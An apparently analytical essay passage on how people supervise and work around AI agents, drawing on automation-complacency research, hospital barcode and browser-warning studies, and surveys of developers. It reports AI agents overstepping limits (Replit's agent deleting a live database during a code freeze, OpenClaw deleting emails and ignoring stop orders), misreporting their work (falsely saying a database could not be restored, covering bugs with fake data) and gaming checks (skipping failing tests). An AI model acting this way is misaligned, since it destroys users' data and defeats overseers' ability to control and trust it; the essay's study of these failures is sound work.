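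The evidence is stronger for the first part than for the second. The paper cites Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that experienced developers overseeing coding agents trusted the agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but they don't show that anyone's ability has declined, since a busy expert might take them from the start. As evidence of decline, the paper cites research on automation and AI use in several fields, developers' own accounts of losing focus, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. Essay writing isn't supervision, and brain activity during assisted writing doesn't show how well someone would later catch an agent's mistake. The loss of skill is plausible, but this evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting it is among people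 who supervise agents.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies use approvals and other user behaviour to evaluate and train their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which encourage users to look even less closely. This could happen without any developer intending it. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not show that it has happened to a deployed agent.

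They ask developers to build several supports into the product:

- It could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask what assumption an approval rests on.
- Fixed limits on what the agent may do alone would save the user's attention for decisions that need it.
- The agent could complete a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, after automated checks of anything that doesn't require judgement.
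- Planted errors, which the authors call canaries, could test whether the user is still paying attention.

They ask deployers, the organisations that use agents, to have staff regularly do the underlying work unaided, schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. They also want the overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approving the result, which a developer working alone can't easily arrange.

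Of these proposals, showing changes in batches should reduce hidden labour, but recording a view in advance and practising unaided add to it. The authors accept the extra work because they put good oversight ahead of saving time. They also concede that people may dislike systems that make them less reliant on AI, and that tracking review times and planted errors amounts to workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to evaluate workers' performance.

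Some people object that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Proponents of this view reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real, but it shows only that supervising an agent is harder, and pilots did learn to manage difficult automation with training. The proponents' reply to those who expect better tools to solve the problem is more convincing. They argue that an explanation helps only an overseer who is alert enough to examine it, and that no interface can reduce the hours an overseer has to work.

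### What would have to be measured

Theory alone can't settle whether supervision costs more than it is worth. Kantowitz and Campbell, writing about automated cockpits, say that automating a task has no built-in effect on workload in either direction, because the effect depends on the design. For the developer, delegation saves time only if

time to do the task alone > time to instruct + time to supervise + time to correct and repair.

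Supervision work is hidden if people leave it out of their estimates. It defeats the purpose of delegating only if it makes delegating a task more work than doing it oneself. A company that plans for every hour of review has no hidden supervision, even if the hours are many, and a developer who never counts her review hours may still save a lot of time by delegating.

A fair test would randomly assign comparable tasks to people working with and without an agent, hold the results to the same standard, and record all the time that using the agent takes, including a share of the time spent writing rules files and the hours colleagues spend reviewing the code or fixing it later. Repairs may be needed far from the original task. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a small mistake by an agent can cascade through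 a workflow. Waiting time should count only if the developer can't use it for something else. Someone who can't program at all has no unaided time to compare against, so the sensible comparison is with hiring a programmer or doing without the software.

Even a complete time log would not measure effort, since an hour of anxious watching is more tiring than an hour of routine typing. Kantowitz and Campbell list how aviation researchers measure it: people's own ratings, their performance on the main task and on a second task done alongside it, and physiological signs. To find out how much of the supervision is unnecessary, researchers could vary the number of checks while keeping the agent and the tasks the same, and see whether more errors get through with fewer checks.

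Measuring loss of skill needs a longer study. Researchers would have to test people without an agent at the start and again after months of using one, and compare them with a similar group who had kept working by hand. They would also need to test how well both groups find faults planted in an agent's work, because someone could become slower at writing code and still be good at spotting errors in it.

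## The view that workarounds give a false sense of safety

On the third reading, rewording, restricting and supervising can make users feel safer while leaving most of the risk in place, which makes the time spent on them harder to justify. Suppose the developer with the failing test adds "change only this file", sees the agent comply for two weeks, and comes to assume that it can't change other files. She gives it larger tasks and stops checking which files it changed. When the agent next ignores the instruction, it can do more damage than before she added it.

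This argument holds only if the workaround is weaker than it looks and somebody relies on it, either by checking less or by giving the agent more access.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research. In a typical experiment, participants at a simplified flight simulator steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges and occasionally misses a fault. Participants overlook more faults than when they monitor the gauges without automation. They also overlook more when the system's reliability stays constant than when it varies. When monitoring the gauges is their only task, they catch nearly every fault.

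Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. Users of agents are normally in this situation, since people usually delegate a task so that they can do something else.

The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. One reason is that when a system rarely fails, skipping a check usually has no consequences, which makes the next check seem less necessary. People who encounter failures during training check more thoroughly than people who are only told that failures occur, but they can still become complacent.

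Reasonable trust can look much like complacency from the outside. Someone with several jobs to do should check least often on the machine that fails least. The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss a fault that occurs between two checks, so a missed fault does not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to work out how often the person should have checked, given how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure does. Skimming an agent's edits may be sensible when the developer can undo them, but reckless when the agent is changing a customer database. A workaround can distort the developer's judgement of how closely to check if it lowers her estimate of the failure rate by more than it lowers the rate itself.

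### Barcodes on doorjambs

Hospitals have a well-documented case of a check that lost its meaning. In a barcode medication system, the nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the drug's package before giving the drug. The software compares both with the doctor's order and raises an alert if either doesn't match.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff used two such systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medication, making 62 structured observations and shadowing 31 nurses. They also interviewed 29 nurses, as well as pharmacists and managers, and attended staff meetings. They took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how its medication process could fail, and examined a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types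 of workaround and 31 probable causes.

In one type of workaround, staff copied a patient's wristband barcode and stuck the copy to a doorjamb, a clipboard or the scanner, or kept it in a supply room. Some wore copies on belt rings or on their sleeves. A nurse could then scan the copy and the drug without going to the bedside. The software would confirm that the patient code matched the order and record that the nurse had identified the patient. But the scan showed only that she had a copy of the right barcode. If she then walked into the wrong room, no alarm would sound, and the record would look the same as if she had checked the wristband.

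Most of the causes were ordinary obstacles. Computer carts didn't fit through doors, batteries died, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. Koppel and colleagues found no malice in any of the workarounds and thought design deficiencies had caused many of them.

The logs also recorded overrides, in which a nurse documents a dose without a confirming scan. Nurses did this for 10.3% of 307,698 medication administrations. The paper's abstract also reports overrides for "4.2% of patients", but that percentage is based on 142,203 occasions on which patients received medication, so the same patient could be counted many times. (One intermediate count in that calculation, 3,785, doesn't fit the other figures, though the 4.2% does.) In 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides, the stated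 reason was that the barcode would not scan.

An override at least leaves a record that the confirming scan is missing, whereas a scan of the doorjamb is recorded as a successful check. The researchers learned of the copied barcodes from observation, interviews and meetings, not from the logs, so the 10.3% doesn't include them, and nobody knows how common they were.

The nurse who scans a doorjamb presumably knows that she has not checked the patient, but people who later rely on the record get a false sense of safety. An agent's approval log can mislead in the same way. If the developer clicks "approve" on forty edits without reading them, her manager sees forty approvals by a human. This may be the most troubling form of the argument, because it applies even when the person using the workaround isn't fooled.

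Some nurses trusted the scanner too much. Koppel and colleagues list a "false sense of security" among the 31 causes of workarounds, because staff who expected the system to catch mistakes didn't check the wristband or the drug's name and dose themselves. But the software depended on staff to scan the real wristband.

The study did not measure medication errors or harm to patients, so it can't show how often these habits hurt anyone. But *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of qualitative studies, found that a poor fit with clinical work could easily undermine the benefits of scanning.

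### Browser warnings

Another objection to permission prompts is that people dismiss such messages out of habit. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested a similar belief about web browsers, using the browsers' own usage reports to record what people did after 25,405,944 security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect a computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that try to trick the user. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't verify a site's identity, which may mean an attack or just a badly configured site. Users could click through all of these warnings to reach the site, and the table shows how often they did.

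| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, so habit can't fully explain why people ignore them. The wide gap between the browsers on SSL warnings suggests that design matters, but part of the gap arises because the rates are calculated per warning shown. Firefox by default saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one suspect site and visits another nine times. She clicks through 90% of her warnings in Chrome and 50% in Firefox, though her behavior is the same. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright where Firefox let users decide, which could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. The Firefox SSL figure is also less certain because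 it comes from users of a pre-release version.

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues separated the effect of design from these other differences by showing randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. Click-through fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. After allowing for Firefox's extra confirmation box, they attributed between a third and a half of the gap between the browsers to design. Adding a picture of a policeman did not help, and neither did requiring an extra click, since 98% of users who took the first step also took the second.

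Akhawe and Felt did find signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, and they clicked through the common error faster. Of the Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds.

These results suggest that prompts can help, but permission prompts for agents may work less well than the malware warnings did. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas an agent that asks before every edit mostly asks about harmless ones. Its prompts are more like Chrome's SSL warning, which reappeared on every visit and was often a false alarm. An allow-rule, which lets a class of actions run without asking, works like Firefox's remembered exception. It saves the user from answering the same question repeatedly, but one decision then covers cases she hasn't seen yet.

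### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database after more than 100 hours of work. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,000 companies. It belonged to a demo app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, but the data was real.

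Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The project's rules file also told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. After a query made the database look empty, the agent still ran a command that changed it. The agent later attributed this to panic, but that after-the-fact explanation is poor evidence of the cause.

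The freeze and the rules file were meant to restrict the agent, but both were only written instructions to the model, and the product did not block commands that violated them. "There is no way to enforce a code freeze," Lemkin wrote two days after reporting the deletion, in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). By his account, the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

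He had also assumed that the preview and live versions of his app used separate databases, but at the time Replit used one database for both. Separate databases would have been a real barrier, as staging-only credentials would have been at PocketOS.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it, but the restore worked. Lemkin had been relying on a protection that didn't exist, and for a while he didn't know about the restore feature, although The Stack noted that Replit's introductory documentation already described it.

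It is less clear that the freeze made him feel safe. He had already complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data, and someone who repeats an instruction eleven times presumably doubts that it is working. The case is therefore strong evidence that the instruction did not constrain the agent, but weaker evidence that it reassured him. The shared database fits the argument better, because SaaStr admits the team had never considered that the database might be shared.

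Replit responded by separating the databases, and each published app now has its own production database, according to its current documentation. The company also announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking changes. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own Mac mini. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in TechBriefly, 2026), but it deleted more than 200 emails.

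Yue had tried the set-up for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, where it worked. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, citing Yue's post, that the agent lost her original instruction in the real inbox. The real inbox was larger, and LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* places the failure during "compaction", when the software shortens the earlier part of a long session so that the model has room to continue. The software usually does this by summarising, and a summary can leave out an instruction.

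Yue expected her instruction to stop the agent from acting until she approved. It could do so only while it remained in the text the model was working from. Once the summary dropped it, the agent still had a task and full access to her mail. Writing the instruction in capitals would not necessarily have kept it in the summary. A connection that let the agent read messages but not delete them would have prevented deletions regardless of what the summary left out.

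Her means of stopping the agent was equally weak. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she orders it to stop by instant message. The orders had no effect, and she wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised that it would not happen again. That promise is also only text, and a later session may not contain it.

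Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", which seems a little harsh. Trying an agent on unimportant mail first is what a careful person does, and weeks of success gave her some reason to trust it. Her trust looks more reasonable than complacent, but the trial was unrepresentative because the small inbox apparently never tested whether the instruction would survive a long session. Still, the episode is a clearer example of the third reading than the Replit case, because she gave the agent access to her real mail after a weak barrier had appeared to work.

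### The case for weak checks

Both incidents became news because something went wrong, and people rarely post that their agent asked before deleting an email. Estimating how often such instructions fail would require knowing how many people give similar ones and come to no harm. Tang and colleagues can't provide that rate either, because they counted only episodes in which a developer had objected to something.

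Still, a single deletion during a freeze shows that the product did not enforce the freeze. That may matter more than the average failure rate to a user deciding whether to connect an agent to data she can't replace.

Defenders of weak checks can also point to the hospitals, where the system that staff were working around still caught mistakes. Over a year at four of them, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change what they were doing, for example by switching to a different drug or patient. Koppel and colleagues report this figure from unpublished data, and some of the mismatches that triggered the alerts might have done no harm. Firefox users could also dismiss a malware warning with one click, but they turned back about 93% of the time.

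Whether a weak check leaves the user better off depends on how she responds to it. Suppose that "change only this file" halves the chance that the agent damages another file during a task. If the developer otherwise works as before, her expected losses also halve. If she feels safe enough to hand over three times as many tasks of the same kind, her expected losses rise by half. In general, a workaround increases expected losses when

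share of the original risk that remains × growth in exposure > 1.

Exposure here means both how often the agent acts unchecked and how much damage it could do each time. Greater losses may be worth accepting if the extra tasks are valuable enough, but the user can judge that well only if she knows how weak the check is.

The incidents don't provide either number. Researchers could estimate the first by running the same tasks with and without the workaround, and the second by recording how much access people grant the agent and how much they check its work before and after adopting the workaround. They could also ask users what would happen if the agent attempted a forbidden action, then have it attempt one in a test copy. A user who correctly answers that nothing would stop the agent, and keeps backups for that reason, can keep using the instruction without being misled by it.

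## The view that workarounds are ordinary skilled work

On the fourth reading, most workarounds are competent delegation. No instruction covers every circumstance, so anyone who hands over a task leaves some decisions to the other party. A competent person allows for this, as managers do with new employees. If this is right, a product team that counts workarounds to find missing features is mostly counting normal work, and the hours users spend on them are part of the time it takes to delegate to anyone.

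### Suchman on plans

The best-known version of the argument comes from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) opposed the idea, then standard in cognitive science, that plans in people's heads direct what they do. She began by comparing two ways of crossing the open sea. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the western Pacific, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman claimed that all purposeful action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, however carefully someone has planned it.

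On this account, plans still matter as resources that people use to think ahead and to explain afterwards what they did, but their actions depend on what they encounter as they act. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to see it. She concludes that the vagueness of plans "is not a fault" for the same reason.

Instructions are incomplete in the same way, and adding detail doesn't make them complete. Suchman describes an exercise by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood each other to mean. The more precision he demanded, the longer the task became. When he told them to assume he would know only what their words literally stated, they gave up and called the task impossible, because every explanation added something else to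 explain.

The developer with the failing test would do no better. "Change only this file" doesn't settle whether the agent may create a temporary file, or what it should do if the fault lies elsewhere. She may not even know that she cares about the other two files until she sees them rewritten. Suchman notes that people often recognise a goal only when they come across it. This fits the finding in *Programming by Chat* that developers' corrections often introduced constraints they had never stated.

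### Gasser on computing and routine work

Leslie Gasser reached a similar conclusion in 1986 from research on computing in organisations. According to *A chronology of definitions*, Gasser argued that each task depends on the work of many other people, who have their own commitments, so the resources for a task are often inadequate or of the wrong kind. Gasser called this "resource slip", and it can affect time, money and attention as well as technology.

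Gasser described three responses. Fitting means adjusting the system or the work so that they suit each other better, as the developer does when she rewords her request to suit the agent. Augmenting means doing extra work to make up for the mismatch, as she does when she reads every edit. Working around means deliberately using computing in ways its designers didn't intend, or avoiding it and getting the job done by other means. She works around the agent when she locks her files with a setting meant for something else. Only the last is a workaround in Gasser's sense, but all three are part of ordinary work.

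*The organization is a repair shop*, a case study of a metal-working company, supports the idea that such work doesn't end when a better system arrives. The company replaced the software it used to plan and run its business, and its staff were constantly fixing things both before and after the switch. The evidence is thin because it comes from one company in the middle of a major change, and it doesn't show that the amount of fixing stayed the same. Still, the case gives some reason to doubt that the next version of a tool will remove the need for adjustment.

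### Working to rule

Labour disputes show how heavily work depends on things nobody has written down. Employees who "work to rule" do only what their contracts and rulebooks require. Railway staff might carry out every listed check in full and refuse any task outside their job descriptions. Trains then run late although nobody has broken a rule. The tactic puts pressure on an employer because the service normally relies on staff to judge which rules matter at a given moment.

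An agent could work to rule by changing the failing test to accept the wrong answer. The test would pass, and the request did not rule that out. However, railway staff know what they are withholding and can resume it when the dispute ends, whereas an agent may not know what the developer took for granted. The railway example also has a lesson that is less helpful to the fourth reading. If following the rulebook stops the trains, some of the rules may be badly written, and the people who could rewrite them have not noticed because the staff usually use good sense.

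### Why no contract is complete

Economists' work on incomplete contracts explains more precisely why so much goes unwritten. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this work to reward functions, the scoring rules from which some AI systems learn, but much of the argument also applies to a typed request. The paper starts from the ideal of a complete contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the goals of the person who hired it.

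Nobody can write a complete contract. People can't foresee every circumstance or unambiguously describe every one they do foresee. A court may be unable to verify that a condition has occurred. Thinking of a clause, drafting it and enforcing it may cost more than it is worth. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they will know more later. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't provide for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten.

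People manage with such contracts because courts and social norms in effect add the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier AI safety research, in which a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone then puts a vase in its path. The robot gets a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking things, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired to carry the boxes walks around it, though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty.

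A fixed rule such as "never break anything" would not give the robot the same ability. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical supplies, breaking the vase may be right, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system must be able to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and count that against those actions.

Their paper predates agents built on language models, which have learned from vast amounts of human writing and often stay within limits that nobody stated. But an agent can't lose its job or pay damages, and it may start each session with no memory of how the team works. The user therefore has to do some of what courts and colleagues would otherwise do. She spells out terms that would normally go without saying, and she checks work that a person might have done carefully to protect their reputation. So even if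 every delegation involves gaps, delegating to an agent can leave the user with more of them to fill.

### How experienced developers control agents

The most direct evidence for the fourth reading comes from skilled professionals. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues studied developers with at least three years of professional experience for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). They watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each on tasks of their own choosing, interviewed them, and analysed survey answers from 99 others. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people accept what an agent writes and, in Andrej Karpathy's words, "forget that the code even exists".

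Eleven of the 13 participants controlled the design of the software, and the other two were only fixing faults. Of the eleven, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan that the agent had drafted, and one had the agent polish a plan he had written. Two of the plans had at least 70 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across participants was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer listed all the steps for a new feature and ended the request with "Please do just step 1 now."

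Supervision depended on how well the developers knew the field. Nine, all working within their expertise, reviewed every change. Three who were working outside their expertise didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tried out the results, and two of them refused to let it install extra software packages. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked.

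The survey results also support this view. Twenty-eight respondents said agents were suitable for following a well-defined plan, and two disagreed. All seven who mentioned vague or open-ended tasks considered agents unsuitable for such work. No respondent thought agents could replace human decision-making. Respondents still enjoyed working with agents, rating their enjoyment at 5.1 out of 6 on average compared with developing software without them.

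These developers wanted correct, readable code, and many were responsible for software that other people used. They didn't describe control as a chore that the product had forced on them. They reviewed changes, ran tests and kept earlier versions to go back to. Programmers had long used these methods on each other's work, so the methods can't be merely a reaction to agents' faults.

One limit of the study is that Huang and colleagues recruited the survey respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and deliberately sought out enthusiasts. Of the 4,141 people they invited, 249 responded. They also didn't compare the results of developers who kept control with those of developers who let the agent run, so the study shows what experienced people choose to do but not whether it gives better results.

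Taste does not entirely explain the control, since eight of the 13 participants said that agents might do more than asked, for instance by creating extra files or rewriting whole sections. One was annoyed when the agent changed a file he was editing. Huang and colleagues themselves call for better interfaces for planning and for understanding why an agent has failed or stopped responding, so they evidently see some of the trouble as a design problem.

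### Gaps that somebody could close

Even if some gap is unavoidable, any particular gap may be avoidable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that misalignment sometimes results from bad drafting alone. They find those cases less interesting, but someone deciding whether to change a product may find them the most interesting.

The economic argument itself suggests how to tell the difference. Spelling out a condition is worthwhile when

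chance that it matters × loss if it is missing > cost of thinking of it and writing it down.

For one developer and one task, writing the condition may well take more effort than it saves, so leaving it out is sensible. But if a hundred thousand developers keep typing "change only this file", the maker can compare their combined losses with the cost of building one default. Contract law works in much the same way. Courts can supply a standard term, which the parties can often override, so that buyers of peas don't each have to write a clause about rot. A gap that keeps recurring in the same form is therefore probably avoidable.

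Incompleteness also can't excuse an agent that ignores what the user did write. If the contract says Tuesday and the peas arrive on Friday, the seller has broken a term. Tang and colleagues traced more than twice as many episodes of pushback to ignored instructions as to underspecified requests. A follower of Suchman could reply that even a clear instruction needs interpretation, so some apparent breaches may be honest disagreements about meaning. But it would take a great many such disagreements to make underspecified requests the larger group. The argument from incomplete contracts therefore seems to cover the smaller part of users' complaints.

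Suchman's own case study supports a similar limit. She recorded people using a photocopier with a computerised help system that gave them instructions one at a time. Two users wanted four copies of a three-page document. The system instructed them to place all their originals in the feeder, but they put in only the first page because they believed they had to copy each page separately. The machine could detect only that the feeder contained paper, so it made four copies of page one. One user then swapped in the second page and waited for the system to respond, while the system was still waiting for her to remove the first.

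The instruction was incomplete, as all instructions are. A person standing beside the copier would have seen the other two pages in her hand and spoken up. Suchman argued that face-to-face conversation works because people can notice and repair misunderstandings as they arise, and that the machine had too little access to the situation to do the same. Her theory implies that designers can't write complete instructions, so they should make misunderstandings easier to catch.

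One can separate ordinary delegation from compensation for a fault by imagining the same request going to a capable colleague. The developer might well ask a colleague for a plan, and she would normally review the changes. She probably wouldn't make her files read-only to keep the colleague out of them, or repeat an instruction eleven times in capital letters, as Jason Lemkin did with Replit's agent. Researchers could test this by having developers delegate matched tasks to agents and to people, then counting the limits and checks they use with each. The difference between the two counts would show how much ordinary delegation doesn't explain.

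### Faults that experts can absorb

A user's skill can also hide an agent's faults. In Huang and colleagues' study, 11 of the 13 observed developers and 65 of the 99 surveyed said that their existing expertise was critical to using agents well. They could tell when an agent had gone wrong, and many could fix the code by hand. This expertise makes them good guides to effective practice but poor judges of how much a product requires of its users.

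People without that background have fewer options. Huang and colleagues cite research on livestreamed vibe coding in which one user pasted 31 consecutive error messages back to the agent, apparently without understanding them. The novices whom Shome and colleagues observed kept rewording their prompts after Operator had frozen. Like the professionals, both groups gave the agent more information and tried again, but the professionals knew when to stop and do something else.

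Gasser considered workarounds a routine part of office life but still drew lessons for the people who ran the systems. He found that users had trouble getting problems fixed when their working situation conflicted with that of the people responsible for repairs. An experienced developer can often avoid that conflict by fixing the problem herself, so the maker may never hear of it. Someone who can't program has to wait for the maker to fix it.

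## What users do after each kind of failure, and how much can be inferred from it

Each of the four readings draws a conclusion about agents from what their users do. If thousands of people type "change only this file", a product team needs to know which of the five gaps to close. The team can learn this from the workaround alone only if different gaps lead to different workarounds and users notice the failures that the gaps cause. Mittal and colleagues have the best evidence on both points.

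### Failures that people describe on Reddit

The researchers collected 163,487 Reddit posts about using AI agents, and the failure reports they analysed run from January 2025 to June 2026. They instructed a language model to pick out posts that described a specific incident, quote the passage that showed the failure, and exclude general opinions and software crashes. It found 4,367 posts that described a failure. About a third of them described more than one kind, for a total of 6,623 failures.

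The researchers sorted these into 23 categories in seven groups. They started with hand-coded categories and used a model to look for others.

| Group | Share of failures | Largest category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Misreporting its own actions (10.3%) |
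| Overstepping or misjudging authority | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than the evidence allows (3.6%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | (a single category) |
| Passing a check without doing the task | 1.9% | (a single category) |

The most common complaint was about agents that kept running without making progress. One user's agent "apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times". The only other category above 10% was departing from an agreed plan, at 11.5%. These two categories, together with ignored instructions and misreported actions, account for half of all the failures. In one case from the smallest group, an agent asked to make failing tests pass marked them to be skipped.

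These categories describe what the agent did, but they don't establish which gap led to it. In one scenario the researchers later wrote from such posts, a user asks an agent to add four languages to an app. The agent spends half an hour "thinking" and uses up the day's allowance without changing a file. The user had set no time limit, the product may have had no setting for one, and the screen showed a spinner that looked the same whether or not the agent was making progress. All three are specification gaps, and any of them could explain why the user let the agent run.

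Because people choose what to post, the shares are also a poor guide to how often each failure happens, although the Reddit posts do show what can go wrong. Communities for people who run models on their own machines complained most about runaway or idle agents, while posters in the community for Claude, Anthropic's model, were the most likely to mention flattery and misreporting. The mix of reported failures also changed during the 18 months. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes the same problem with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which aviation staff voluntarily report incidents to NASA. How serious an incident seems may affect whether anyone reports it, so the FAA recommends using the reports to identify hazards and generally not to determine distributions or trends.

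### From the failure to the remedy

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who used agents heavily, most of them at least once a day. Nearly half worked in software engineering. Each person read five scenarios of about 150 words, one for each of five categories of failure. A language model wrote the scenarios from Reddit reports, and the researchers checked them.

The 73 participants said whether they had experienced such a failure and rated how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate similar work again. They also described what they had done or would do, both immediately and in the longer term. Each participant gave five answers, for a total of 365 responses.

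Changing the instructions was the most common longer-term remedy, at 36%, but the choice of remedy also depended on the failure. When an agent had overstepped its authority, people tended to propose changing its permissions. When it had misreported its work or gamed a check, they tended to propose checking the results by hand. Checking by hand makes sense for someone who no longer believes an agent's reports, because asking it for better ones would help little.

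A product team has to reason in the opposite direction, from the remedy back to the failure, and that is harder. If people reword their requests after almost any failure, a reworded request says little about which failure they met. For two possible gaps, A and B,

odds of A over B after seeing a workaround = odds beforehand × (share of people with A who use it ÷ share of people with B who use it).

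A less common, targeted workaround can be better evidence of a particular gap than a popular one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an ignored instruction and a missing control are equally likely to begin with. If 40% of people whose agent ignored an instruction reword their request, and so do 30% of people who lack a control, a reworded request raises the probability of an ignored instruction only from 50% to 57%. If 40% of people who lack a control lock files by hand, but only 10% of people whose agent ignored an instruction do, a locked file raises the probability of a missing control from 50% to 80%. The "change only this file" sentence is probably among the least informative workarounds because it is so easy to type.

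One person may also use several remedies for the same failure. After an agent overstepped, one participant discarded its changes and redid the fix by hand. The participant then began stating the scope of each task explicitly, added an automated check, and resolved to "always review diffs before committing" (a diff lists changed lines). A team that saw only the new prompts would conclude that the participant wanted the agent to follow instructions better, while a team that saw only the reviews would conclude that the agent's summaries needed work.

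That participant rated the failure only "slightly serious". Another threw away an overengineered change, then set time limits and required approval before the agent could expand a task. This participant rated the failure "not at all serious". Both said they would delegate again. The ratings therefore seem to leave out much of the work that the remedies took, as one would expect from the argument about hidden supervision work. A company that used satisfaction scores to decide which failures to fix could overlook this work.

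### People who had lived through a failure and people who imagined it

Of the 365 responses, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure, 114 from people who had not but could imagine it, and 64 from people who thought it would not happen in their work. People who were imagining a failure more often proposed changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often changed their instructions or checked more of the work.

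Mittal and colleagues conclude that experience makes people more pragmatic. They may be right, but the two groups described different mixes of failures. Only five of 17 people had experienced an agent getting around a security control, and only one of 14 had experienced one exposing information. Most answers about these failures were therefore imagined, and tighter permissions are an obvious remedy for both. Comparing remedies within each category would remove this problem, but with 14 to 17 people per category, the comparison would be very rough.

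Another explanation matters more for design. People may propose restrictions in a survey because restrictions sound effective, then find that the product has no suitable setting or that the setting blocks work they need done, and go back to rewording because it is always available. If so, rewording is popular partly because controls are missing, and a team that read its popularity as a preference for better instructions would be mistaken. To help separate these explanations, researchers could ask people who reworded whether they had looked for a setting and, if they tried one, what happened.

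On five-point scales, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who could only imagine it, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar work again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a known tendency in risky choices to give more weight to a risk people have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. They also suggest that experienced users have remedies that work.

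However, the study recruited frequent users, so people who had stopped using agents because of the damage one did were unlikely to take part. The milder ratings could also come from complacency. Someone who has easily recovered from three unwanted edits may have learned how to recover, or may just assume the next one will be as easy to undo.

### Failures that people forget

Before showing participants any scenarios, the researchers asked each of them to recall a time when an agent failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After participants read the scenarios, each category was recognised from experience by at least one person. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

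How often participants recalled a category of failure had almost no correlation with how many later said they had experienced it (Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.06). The correlation was also near zero for the number of Reddit reports (0.03). Asking users what goes wrong or reading their forum posts may therefore give a poor picture of which failures are common.

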